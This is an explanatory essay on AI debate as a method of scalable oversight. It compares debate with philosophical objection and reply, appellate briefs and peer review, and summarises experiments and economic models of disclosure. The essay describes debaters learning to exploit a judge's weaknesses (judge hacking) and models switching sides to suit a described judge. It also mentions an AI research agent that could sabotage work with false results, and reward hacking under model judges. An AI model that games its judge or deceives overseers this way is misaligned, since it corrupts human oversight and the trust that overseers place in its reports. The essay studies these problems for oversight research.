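# What objection and reply in philosophy, law and peer review teach about AI debate

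## What AI debate is, and how philosophers, appellate lawyers and reviewers argue

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the system the judge declares the winner is rewarded. Supporters of the method hope that hearing the debate will let the judge reach correct verdicts on questions the judge could not have answered alone. In similar but older practices, philosophers publish objections to one another's articles and answer them, lawyers exchange written briefs on appeal, and scientific reviewers criticise papers whose authors then respond. The long record of these practices, good and bad, bears on whether such exchanges reach the truth, what happens to a party who concedes a point, and how polished argument misleads a judge.

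### The supervision problem and the debate game

Most methods of training an AI system to behave well depend at some point on a person judging whether the system's output is good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how this becomes less workable as tasks get harder. On an easy task, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to imitate. On a harder one, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, nobody can demonstrate it, but anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. On still harder tasks, a person cannot judge even a finished and explained answer, because its flaw is too subtle to notice. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) gives the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could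 sabotage the work by producing false results.

One remedy is to have a second system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But an alleged flaw may be spurious, and then somebody has to point that out, and so on. Irving and colleagues turned this regress into a game. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The debates are used for training, and afterwards the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

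"AI safety via debate" bases its argument on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and training on verdicts pushes both agents towards honesty. The paper expresses the hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. It also says that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

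Their example is about choosing a holiday. Someone asks where to go; Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent believes that nothing more it says will change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels certain, because the judge could have felt certain after Bob's first answer, and again after Alice's objection, while lacking a fact that mattered each time.

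The debate follows a single line of argument, whereas a conversation between friends would range over beaches, temperatures and the time of year. If Alice had answered the suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should have lost, because she had proposed Alaska and Bali was a sufficient answer to it. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind the end point of training, where both agents already use the best arguments available. The tree of all possible points and counterpoints is far too large to show anyone, but a single path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go can guess which of two professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

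### How much a limited judge could settle

The paper makes this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It replaces the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If one system gives H a proposed solution x to check, and there is no opponent, H can settle questions up to the class NP, where the answer is yes when some x exists for which H(q, x) accepts.

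When Alice has an opponent, Bob, she picks x, he picks y, and she wins only if her x survives every y he might choose. Logicians write this as ∃x∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula and lets debate settle harder questions. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can lead the same limited judge to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

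For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 2¹⁰⁰, too many for any judge to go through. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob names the false part again, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge, who has done some addition and subtraction along the way, now tests that number for primality, and Alice loses if her original total was false.

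The argument assumes that Bob can always tell which half is false. Irving and colleagues gave their debaters unlimited computing power and called the result only an analogy. A later theoretical paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), also limits the debaters' computing time and identifies protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer still has the higher expected payoff. Human trials at OpenAI had already turned up obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with an error that neither debater can locate with reasonable effort.

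The 2018 paper also reported one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could identify a digit from six randomly chosen pixels 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who saw the whole image each declared a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and then took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels chosen this way, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time.

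### Two kinds of gap, and the experiments of 2023 and 2024

The debaters in the digit experiment had seen something the judge had not, but they were no cleverer than the judge in any interesting sense. This is an information gap, where debaters can see material hidden from the judge. In a capability gap, everyone has the same material but the debaters reason better. The worry about advanced AI concerns both gaps, but an information gap is much easier to set up in a laboratory, and most of the early evidence comes from experiments of that kind.

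*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare debate with. In consultancy, a single system, the consultant, argues to the judge with no opponent. The judge can ask questions, and the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones that sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who asks one chatbot a question and then decides whether to believe the answer is in much the same position as the judge.

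The first results with language are dated, because the models are several generations old. Michael and colleagues used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read, apart from short verified quotations. With human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 in the debaters' place, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is no real difference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and stronger model debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test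 to nine tasks, with model judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, the gain over the unaided judge was small for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and not significant for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate than without one.

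A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor guide, as Kenton and colleagues remark, so comparing debate with an unaided judge is a harder test than comparing it with consultancy. Debate clearly beat the unaided judge only when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and some of that benefit may have had little to do with argument. Kenton and colleagues take a side experiment by Khan and colleagues to suggest that the verified quotations contributed more to accuracy than the debaters' reasoning did. Judges who could read the text themselves did better than those who relied on a debate.

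Later studies without hidden texts report somewhat more encouraging results for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging COVID-19 claims were 70.1% accurate after debate and 60.0% accurate after consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people's judgments improved on their prior beliefs, while results for model judges were mixed.

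### Article, brief and review

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, likened the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Irving and colleagues wrote that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. The human practices share their basic parts with AI debate, but differ in almost everything around those parts. In each, one party raises an objection, a statement that a named premise, inference or conclusion of the other side is wrong, with a reason. The other party may give a reply, or may make a concession, openly granting a point or the whole case.

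René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) is an early model of objection and reply in philosophy. Before printing the book, Descartes had the manuscript sent to critics, largely through the friar Marin Mersenne, and the first edition included six sets of objections with his replies. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes relies on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists, and then relies on God to guarantee that such perceptions are true. Philosophers now call this the Cartesian circle. Descartes answered that we need the guarantee only for what we remember having perceived clearly, not for what we are perceiving clearly now. Readers got both sides without a verdict, and scholars still disagree about whether the reply works.

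In a modern journal the same exchange is slower and leaves less room for argument. An author publishes an article, a critic submits a short discussion note, and the author may answer. The Journal of Philosophy's *Memo to Authors* allows 12,000 words for an article and 5,000 for a response, which must concern one of the journal's own articles. The Aristotelian Society's *Discussion Notes & Replies* sets a limit of 2,000 words. The Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy's *Discussion Note Instructions* allows 3,000 and also welcomes notes on work published elsewhere. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science's *Letters to the Editors* explains that the journal sets a very high bar for discussion notes to save room for original work, and now takes short letters to fill the gap.

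Philosophy journals differ on who gets the last word. Under Hume Studies' *Discussion Notes* policy, referees assess the criticism as they would any submission, and the criticised author may reply or, if the mistake is real, first publish a correction or retraction that credits the critic. One version of The Journal of Philosophy's instructions rules out replies to published comments, so the critic has the last word. Even where replies are allowed, authors don't have to answer, and most philosophers seldom publish replies.

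An appeal, by contrast, follows a timetable. The appellant, who lost in the lower court, files an opening brief; the appellee, who won there, files an answering brief; the appellant may then file a reply brief. The federal rule, reproduced in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 31. Serving and Filing Briefs*, allows 40, 30 and 21 days respectively. If the appellant files nothing, the appellee can move to dismiss the appeal, and an appellee who files nothing needs the court's permission to speak at oral argument. In *Some Thoughts on Reply Briefs*, Wolfman (2023), writing as the director of an appellate clinic, calls the reply "often the appeal's fulcrum", because the appellant learns what the other side really contests only from the answering brief. The reply is usually limited to half the length of a main brief and is generally the last major document the judges read. A panel, normally of three judges,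 then decides the appeal on the record made in the lower court.

Peer review takes place before publication and mostly in private. An editor screens a submission and sends it to referees, usually two at the journal Philosophical Papers, who report their objections. If the paper is promising, the author typically revises it and sends it back with a letter that answers the reports point by point. At the large machine-learning conferences, authors instead get a short period before the decision to post a response, often called a rebuttal. The referees both raise objections and advise the editor or conference chair on whether the author has met them, a dual role that no lawyer on appeal has. The editor or chair then decides, which ends the exchange. The Journal of Philosophy treats repeated attempts to contact its staff about a paper after a final decision as harassment.

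| | AI debate | Philosophy journals | Appeals | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the side | Each agent, in the 2018 proposal; the researchers, in most experiments | The author picks a thesis, the critic a target | The result below and the client's interest fix it | The author defends the submission; referees choose their own objections |
| Who judges | A person or a weaker model | Editors decide what to print; readers decide who is right, if anyone does | A panel of judges | An editor or chair, on the referees' advice |
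| What ends the exchange | A turn limit, a resignation or the judge's decision | Journal policy, or loss of interest | The court's decision | The decision letter |
| What the loser loses | The reward for that game | Some standing, perhaps; the article remains in print | The client's money, liberty or legal claim | The author loses publication there and can submit elsewhere; a referee loses nothing |
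| Whether the truth is later known | Yes in experiments with marked answers; often not in the intended uses | Rarely | Rarely; a higher court only adds another verdict | Sometimes, through replication or a discovered error |

### Where the comparison is weakest

Michael and colleagues discuss several familiar complaints about courtroom argument that have less force against AI debate: the richer or more skilful side wins, lawyers ambush each other with late evidence, and trials drag on until people settle against their own interest. Developers can put copies of the same model on both sides, and long exchanges between machines cost little. Developers also can't easily adopt the usual alternative, the inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate investigates, because an AI magistrate would already have to be truth-seeking, which is what debate is meant to achieve.

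The serious difference is that the verdict in AI debate is used to train the debaters. A lawyer may learn something from the opinion in a lost appeal, and over a career may work out what particular judges like to hear, but the lawyer also owes the court a duty of candour and can lose a licence for breaking it. In the debate game Irving and colleagues designed, developers would run the game a very large number of times and adjust the debaters each time towards whatever had won. If the judge has a regular weakness, this training is likely to lead debaters to it, and they can then win by exploiting it instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. The digit experiment already had a small instance of this. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread across the digits, while the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, probably because those digits are hard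 to rule out from inked pixels alone. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which debaters trained against a model judge learned to hack it even as accuracy rose.

So the record of human argument probably understates how much trained debaters would exploit a judge's weaknesses. The 2023 and 2024 experiments have the same limitation, because their model debaters were prompted rather than trained on a long run of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues add that their models had been trained for honesty, which may have made them worse at lying than a debater trained only to win.

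Philosophy poses a different difficulty because it has no answer key. Michael and colleagues can report 84% accuracy because somebody had marked the right answers in advance, but nobody can calculate what share of philosophical exchanges reached the right conclusion. We can see whether an objection narrowed a dispute, whether an author conceded anything, or whether the field eventually agreed, but a field can agree and be wrong. Even the experiment's answer key was imperfect: debaters who had read the stories rated a tenth of the questions as entirely arguable and a further 3% as having the wrong answer marked, so the researchers estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5%. People most want AI debate for questions whose answers nobody has been able to mark, and in that respect a philosophy journal is closer to the intended use than a reading test is.

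## Who argues for which side, and what each must disclose

A lawyer on appeal argues for the client who is paying. A philosopher usually argues for a thesis they believe, or at least readers assume so. An AI debater argues for an answer that a researcher assigned or that it picked itself. How a party came to its side affects what a judge can infer from hearing it argue, and what that party has reason to withhold.

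### Hired, convinced or assigned

Courts don't treat a lawyer's argument as testimony about what the lawyer thinks. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, forbid lawyers to state a personal opinion at trial on the justness of a cause. Judges expect each side to be partial and rely on its opponent to correct it.

Philosophy has no such convention. In *Publishing Belief and Self Trust*, Plakias observes that philosophers assume their colleagues believe what they defend in print, and thinks they are probably right. But Plakias denies that any norm requires this belief, having argued in 2019 that an author's attitude has no bearing on an argument's merit. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter defends such a norm for certain claims because it benefits research as a whole.

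In *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, Sarıhan (2022) shifts the question from whether philosophers believe the claims they publish to whether they disclose their reasons against them. Suppose a philosopher opposes interrogation by torture but thinks that one popular objection to it fails. She explains why in an article called "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture". She leaves out the better objections because they would make the article longer and give referees more to attack, and the article wins over a generation of readers. Sarıhan thinks she was wrong to withhold reasons that bore on the claim, and that her lack of belief was only a symptom. A philosopher who doubts every philosophical thesis because philosophers never agree has no such reasons to withhold, and does nothing wrong by publishing.

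A sentence stating what the argument assumes would often fix the problem. Plakias had objected that authors can reasonably expect such caveats to hurt their chances of publication. Sarıhan grants that they might, and blames the pressure to publish. In the article's last footnote, Sarıhan admits to some doubts about its argument but declines to reveal them, adding that a reader who thinks they should have been revealed ought to agree with the article.

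Sarıhan's norm is more useful for AI debate, because a debater's reasons for doubting its answer could help a judge much more than just knowing that the debater disbelieves it.

Researchers have usually assigned the sides. Kenton and colleagues, for example, mostly had two models argue for opposite answers. When one of the two answers is right, this guarantees that one debater argues for it and the other for the wrong one. If both debaters choose freely, they may choose the same wrong answer, and then the judge hears no objection to it. Assignment also handicaps the consultant that debate is usually compared with, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time.

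Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. In their protocol, a proposer writes its own solution to a problem and a critic, like a referee, decides whether to agree with it. The consultant they compared this with also defended its own solution. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and the weaker judge could see both the problem and the solution. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

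Most of the gain came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just repeating them. Five pairings are few, but they show that debate can beat a consultant who isn't forced to lie.

### When a model argues against its own view

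A debater assigned the wrong answer might think it right, in which case defending it isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore ran debates on questions with no answer marked as correct, mostly moral dilemmas, and measured beforehand what each debater believed. They asked four models 300 questions, five times each and then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145. They admit this is a fairly weak test of belief.

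Before some of the debates, the researchers asked a model which side it would prefer to defend and described a judge likely to disagree with its views. For a model that had put doing one's duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. So a debater's free choice of side is poor evidence of what it believes, at least when it knows something about the judge.

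Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, with instructions to stay objective. All four debaters did better when they argued for their own view than against it. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments the same debater had made for and against its own view, without telling it which were which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere argument may need more elaboration, as lying does in people.

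Another possible explanation for the wins is that the judge often already agreed with debaters who were defending their own views. On a typical question, the judge picked the same answer in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing, and models trained on similar text probably share many opinions. Sincere arguments could therefore have won more often without being better. Separating the two explanations would take judges whose opinions differ from the debaters', preferably human ones.

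### How rivalry can force out a fact

If a judge can't rely on the parties' sincerity or on their free choice of side, the judge may do better to rely on their interests. Economists have worked out when this succeeds. In the standard model, which *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) helped to establish, a party can hide evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose a warehouse owner sues a roofer over a leak. The loss was £20,000, £60,000 or £100,000, and the judge thinks these equally likely. A surveyor's report gives the true figure. The judge wants to award exactly that figure, the owner wants as much as possible, and the roofer wants to pay as little as possible.

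In the simplest case, only the owner has the report, and everyone knows this. If it gives £100,000, the owner shows it. The judge can work this out, so would take silence to mean £20,000 or £60,000 and award the average, £40,000. But an owner whose report gives £60,000 would then show it rather than accept £40,000. Silence can now only mean £20,000, and the judge awards that, so the owner never gains by hiding the report. This depends on the judge being sceptical and holding silence against a party known to have the evidence. A credulous judge, who awarded the average of all three figures, £60,000, whenever no report appeared, would overpay every owner who had lost only £20,000.

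Now let the roofer have a copy too, and make the judge credulous.

| True loss | Award if both stay silent | Who gains by showing the report | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £60,000 | The roofer, by £40,000 | £20,000 |
| £60,000 | £60,000 | Nobody | £60,000 |
| £100,000 | £60,000 | The owner, by £40,000 | £100,000 |

Even this judge gets every case right, because the owner corrects a default award that is too low and the roofer corrects one that is too high. Rivalry between the two sides replaces the judge's scepticism, which is the main attraction for AI debate, where the judge is the weak party. There is evidence of a similar effect in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that adding an opponent reduces judge hacking when a model trains on the verdicts of a model judge.

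In the example the report already existed, but somebody normally has to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an economic reason for dividing that work between partisans. Suppose an investigator's pay depends on the decision. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides may leave the decision where it started and go unrewarded for the effort. An advocate for only one side has a clear reason to keep looking. *Partisan Advocates* extends this work and finds that partisan agents also cost less to hire than impartial ones.

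Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two interested parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. According to a 1997 version of the paper, each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which isn't true of improvements in the arbitrator's own information. One explanation is that a well-informed party's silence is evidence, while an arbitrator who searches and finds nothing learns much less.

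### When the fact stays hidden

All this fails if neither side knows the fact. Without a surveyor's report, the judge can only award £60,000, which is wrong by £40,000 in two cases out of three, however long the owner and the roofer argue.

It also fails if the judge can't tell a party who has no evidence from one who is hiding it. Suppose the roofer has no report, and there is an even chance that the owner has one. An owner with a report of £60,000 or £100,000 shows it, while an owner with a report of £20,000 keeps quiet. Out of every six cases, the owner shows a report in two. In three the owner has no report and the average loss is £60,000, and in one the owner is hiding a loss of £20,000. The judge's best award after silence is therefore (3 × £60,000 + £20,000) ÷ 4, or £50,000. This gives the owner who hid the report £30,000 too much, and an owner who lost £100,000 but never had a report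 gets only half of it.

Sometimes both sides gain by staying silent. Suppose the report also reveals that the owner and the roofer broke fire regulations, for which each would pay a £50,000 fine. Showing the report can improve the award for either side by at most £40,000, which is less than the fine, so both keep quiet whatever the loss was. The judge can't hold the silence against one side, because both are silent. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) study rivals who can bargain over what the decision-maker learns. Silence does less harm when it is due only to the cost of presenting evidence. Emons and Fluet (2020), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, find that neither party testifies when the evidence is close to what the judge expected, and in those cases the judge loses little.

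Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, show that trying to remedy concealment by letting each side accuse the other of it can backfire. In their model there are one or two pieces of evidence, and the second, if it exists, settles the case. A party who shows only the first may be hiding the second. A cross-examiner tries to make that party look like a concealer, and sometimes succeeds even when the party is honest.

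For a given body of evidence, cross-examination does not change the overall chance of a wrong decision, because it only shifts some errors from one side's favour to the other's. In the long run it makes decisions worse, because parties put less effort into finding evidence when they expect to win less often. If the party's own lawyer may then ask further questions to repair the damage, errors on a given body of evidence fall below the level without cross-examination, though parties are still discouraged from looking for evidence. In an AI debate, too, a debater can accuse any opponent of hiding something, so the accused debater needs a chance to answer.

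How far the disclosure model applies to AI debate depends on whether the judge lacks information or capability. In the reading experiments, quotations were verified, so the debaters could hide passages but not forge them. They were in almost the same position as the owner and the roofer when each has a copy of the report. When the judge lacks capability, there is no equivalent of the report, only the debaters' arguments, and a judge who can't follow a bad argument may mistake it for a good one. The disclosure model therefore fits the finding that debate helps most across an information gap.

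### Rivals against a neutral investigator

Some models show no overall advantage for partisans over a neutral investigator. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) assume that rival parties each produce their most favourable piece of evidence and the court decides by the difference between the two, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. Partisans know more, but a single freak result can greatly change the most favourable evidence and barely affect the average. They find that neither system dominates. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that rivalry delivers a given standard of justice more cheaply, but that the parties' wealth then limits how much they investigate, which can lead to large inequalities.

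Experiments on the question go back to the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in the 1970s. In a study with Allan Lind, they had law students play investigators who could buy facts about a case. Students who represented a client with a weak case searched harder than neutral investigators, but the extra facts made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was.

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared the two systems in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. Questioning by a judge brought out more hidden facts when only one party knew about them, but rival parties brought out more when the other side had some clue to what was hidden. As with the owner and the roofer, an opponent who has no idea that a report exists can't ask for it. In a companion paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), Block and Parker used their data to test Shin's prediction that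 the two systems will also differ systematically in how they decide when the decisive fact never comes out.

### Duties of candour, and facts nobody checks

Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a court or offer evidence they know to be false. It also requires them to disclose any legal authority they know of from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly against their client's position, if opposing counsel has not cited it. They may then argue that the authority is wrong or doesn't fit the case. Courts usually decide only the points the parties raise, but they are supposed to get the law on those points right, and their decisions bind people who weren't there to argue.

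The duty covers law, not facts, and excludes cases from other jurisdictions and cases the lawyer never found. Lawyers generally need not volunteer facts that hurt their clients, although an opponent in a US civil case can demand documents before trial. The one exception is when a lawyer appears before a judge without the other side, as with some urgent orders, and must reveal all material facts, including the harmful ones. The drafters evidently relied on the opponent to bring out harmful facts in other cases. AI consultancy also has no opponent, but in most experiments the consultant has had no duty of full disclosure.

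Friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs escape much of this checking. Outsiders file them on appeal, often to inform the judges about factual questions, such as whether violent video games harm children. Allison Orr Larsen's *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014) examined factual claims that US Supreme Court justices had taken from such briefs. Some rested on studies that the group filing the brief had paid for, or on material that wasn't publicly available. The trial is over by then, so no witness has been cross-examined on these claims, and page limits leave the parties little room to rebut them alongside their own arguments.

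Larsen's complaint applies to AI debate because a debater can also make claims the judge can't check. A quotation from a shared text is like evidence in the trial record, but a remark about what "several studies" have found is like an amicus fact. The opponent will challenge such a remark only if it knows the remark is wrong and thinks the challenge is worth its limited space.

### When both debaters are copies of one model

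An opponent who knows exactly what you know has no independent information to add. This matters in practice because Irving and colleagues suggested using one model for both sides as an easy way to match the debaters' abilities. Young (2026) proves in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that, under certain assumptions, such a debate gains nothing.

Young represents what each model knows as a region of a mathematical space, and scores answers against a set of written principles. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let η (eta) measure the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. The gain from debate is then √(K² + η²) − K. If K is 0.6 and η is 0.1, the gain is about 0.008, which hardly justifies a debate. If η is also 0.6, the gain is about 0.25, so six times as much private knowledge produces about thirty times the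 gain. For identical models, η and the gain are both zero, so one model criticising its own answer would do as well. Young also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

The proof assumes a judge who applies the principles perfectly, which removes the problem debate was meant to solve. Young shows only that a copy can't help find a better answer than the model could have found alone. A copy may still help a weaker judge recognise a bad answer, and the experiment by Elasky and colleagues suggests that it does. They used one model as both proposer and critic in each pairing, and debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings.

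The remaining danger is an error that both copies share and neither notices. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) give some idea of its size in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions separately and then discuss them for three rounds, with no judge and no reward for winning. Across 6,925 discussions with various models, the copies abandoned a correct majority answer 253 times and corrected a wrong one more than 800 times. So copies catch some of each other's mistakes, presumably because they start with different answers by chance. But in a sample of 200 questions put to GLM-4.6, the majority began wrong on 48, and discussion corrected only 5 of them.

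Using different models would give each debater something of its own to disclose, but Young finds that a large enough reward for winning can prevent disclosure. Suppose each of two models holds half of the best answer. The answer scores 10 if both contribute, 6 if both play safe, and 2 if only one contributes. A model that plays safe also collects a bonus for pressing its own position. With a bonus of 3, the model that speaks first would get 10 by contributing and 9 by playing safe, so it contributes and the other follows. With a bonus of 5, playing safe would get it 11, so it plays safe even though its opponent would have cooperated, and the answer scores 6. Young suggests that pooling knowledge may need weaker rivalry than oversight does, or an openly cooperative arrangement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also worry that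 rewarding debaters for persuading the judge can pull them away from the truth, and propose that models work together to resolve their disagreements instead.

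## How an objection narrows a dispute to something a judge can check

A judge who can't evaluate a whole position may still be able to evaluate one claim in it. A good objection directs the judge to a claim that is small enough to check and important enough that the position fails without it.

The standard example in philosophy is a three-page article that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. Many philosophers thought that to know something is to believe it, to have good reason to believe it, and to be right. Gettier imagined a man, Smith, who has applied for a job. The company's president has told Smith that a rival, Jones, will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and he had good reason for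 it, but it was true by luck, and most readers agree that he didn't know it.

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief had to hold for every possible belief, and no one could check them all. Gettier needed only one belief for which it failed, so readers could set the general theory aside and ask whether Smith, the man in his example, knew what he believed. Gettier also relied on two assumptions his opponents would probably accept. The first was that people can have good reason to believe something false, and the second was that they then also have good reason to believe what they validly deduce from it.

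### Scoring an objection

An objection can target a specific premise and still fail. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes a mock proof that facts alone can establish a moral obligation. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought", and three raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critic objects that "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" is partly a moral claim, and the same raters gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

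You can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes this about Bertie and still think he may marry whomever he likes. But if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Both critics write clearly and address the central point of the argument, so a judge has to think about the premises to tell which objection is better. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection a score of 0.9.

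Cooper and colleagues are interested in questions that have no answer key and no agreed method for finding the answer, but on which arguments still help. They think people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. Their raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. Centrality is how much of the position would collapse if the attacked claims were false. Strength is how far the critic has shown that those claims are false. Reporting that most philosophers reject them gets no credit. Correctness is the share of the critic's statements that are true. Clarity is how precisely a patient reader can work out what the critic means, so a dense proof can score 1. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, such as a complaint about unspecified "nuanced complexities".

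The raters also give an overall score. They start from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position's support the critic has removed. Suppose an author argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, which gives Z a 75% chance. Disproving X would lower this to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique half-refutes X, its strength is 1/2 and it removes about a sixth of the support for Z.

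Multiplying centrality by strength also avoids an ambiguity about what a critique attacks. Suppose a critic condemns approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it fails an unimportant test. One rater may think the critic attacked the whole system and achieved little, and give high centrality and low strength. Another may think the critic proved a minor point, and give low centrality and high strength. The product is the same. For one real critique of approval voting, four raters' strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35.

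The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them. To measure agreement, four raters separately scored the same 52 critiques, two more scored some of them, and the group then spent seven or eight hours discussing the differences. They tried to change scores only for reasons to do with the argument itself. On a weighted measure of all the dimensions, individual raters' scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it.

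Most large disagreements among the raters came from reading a text differently, and discussion usually settled them. In one case, raters who disagreed about a critic's conclusion still came to agree closely on the strength of the argument for it. Three large disagreements remained. In one of these, the critic compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on whether the rater shared the intuition. The raters were a small group, mostly the dataset's creators, so a broader group of philosophers might agree less.

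The best model judge, GPT-5, differed from the final averages by 0.17, more than any of the people did before discussion. When models only had to rank critiques of the same position, GPT-5's error score was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing, and two small models did no better than guessing. Longer reasoning made little difference. These models are more than a year old. The test may overstate their ability, because the creators' long critiques were nearly always strong and model-written ones were mostly weak, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style.

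### When the judge accepts bad counterexamples

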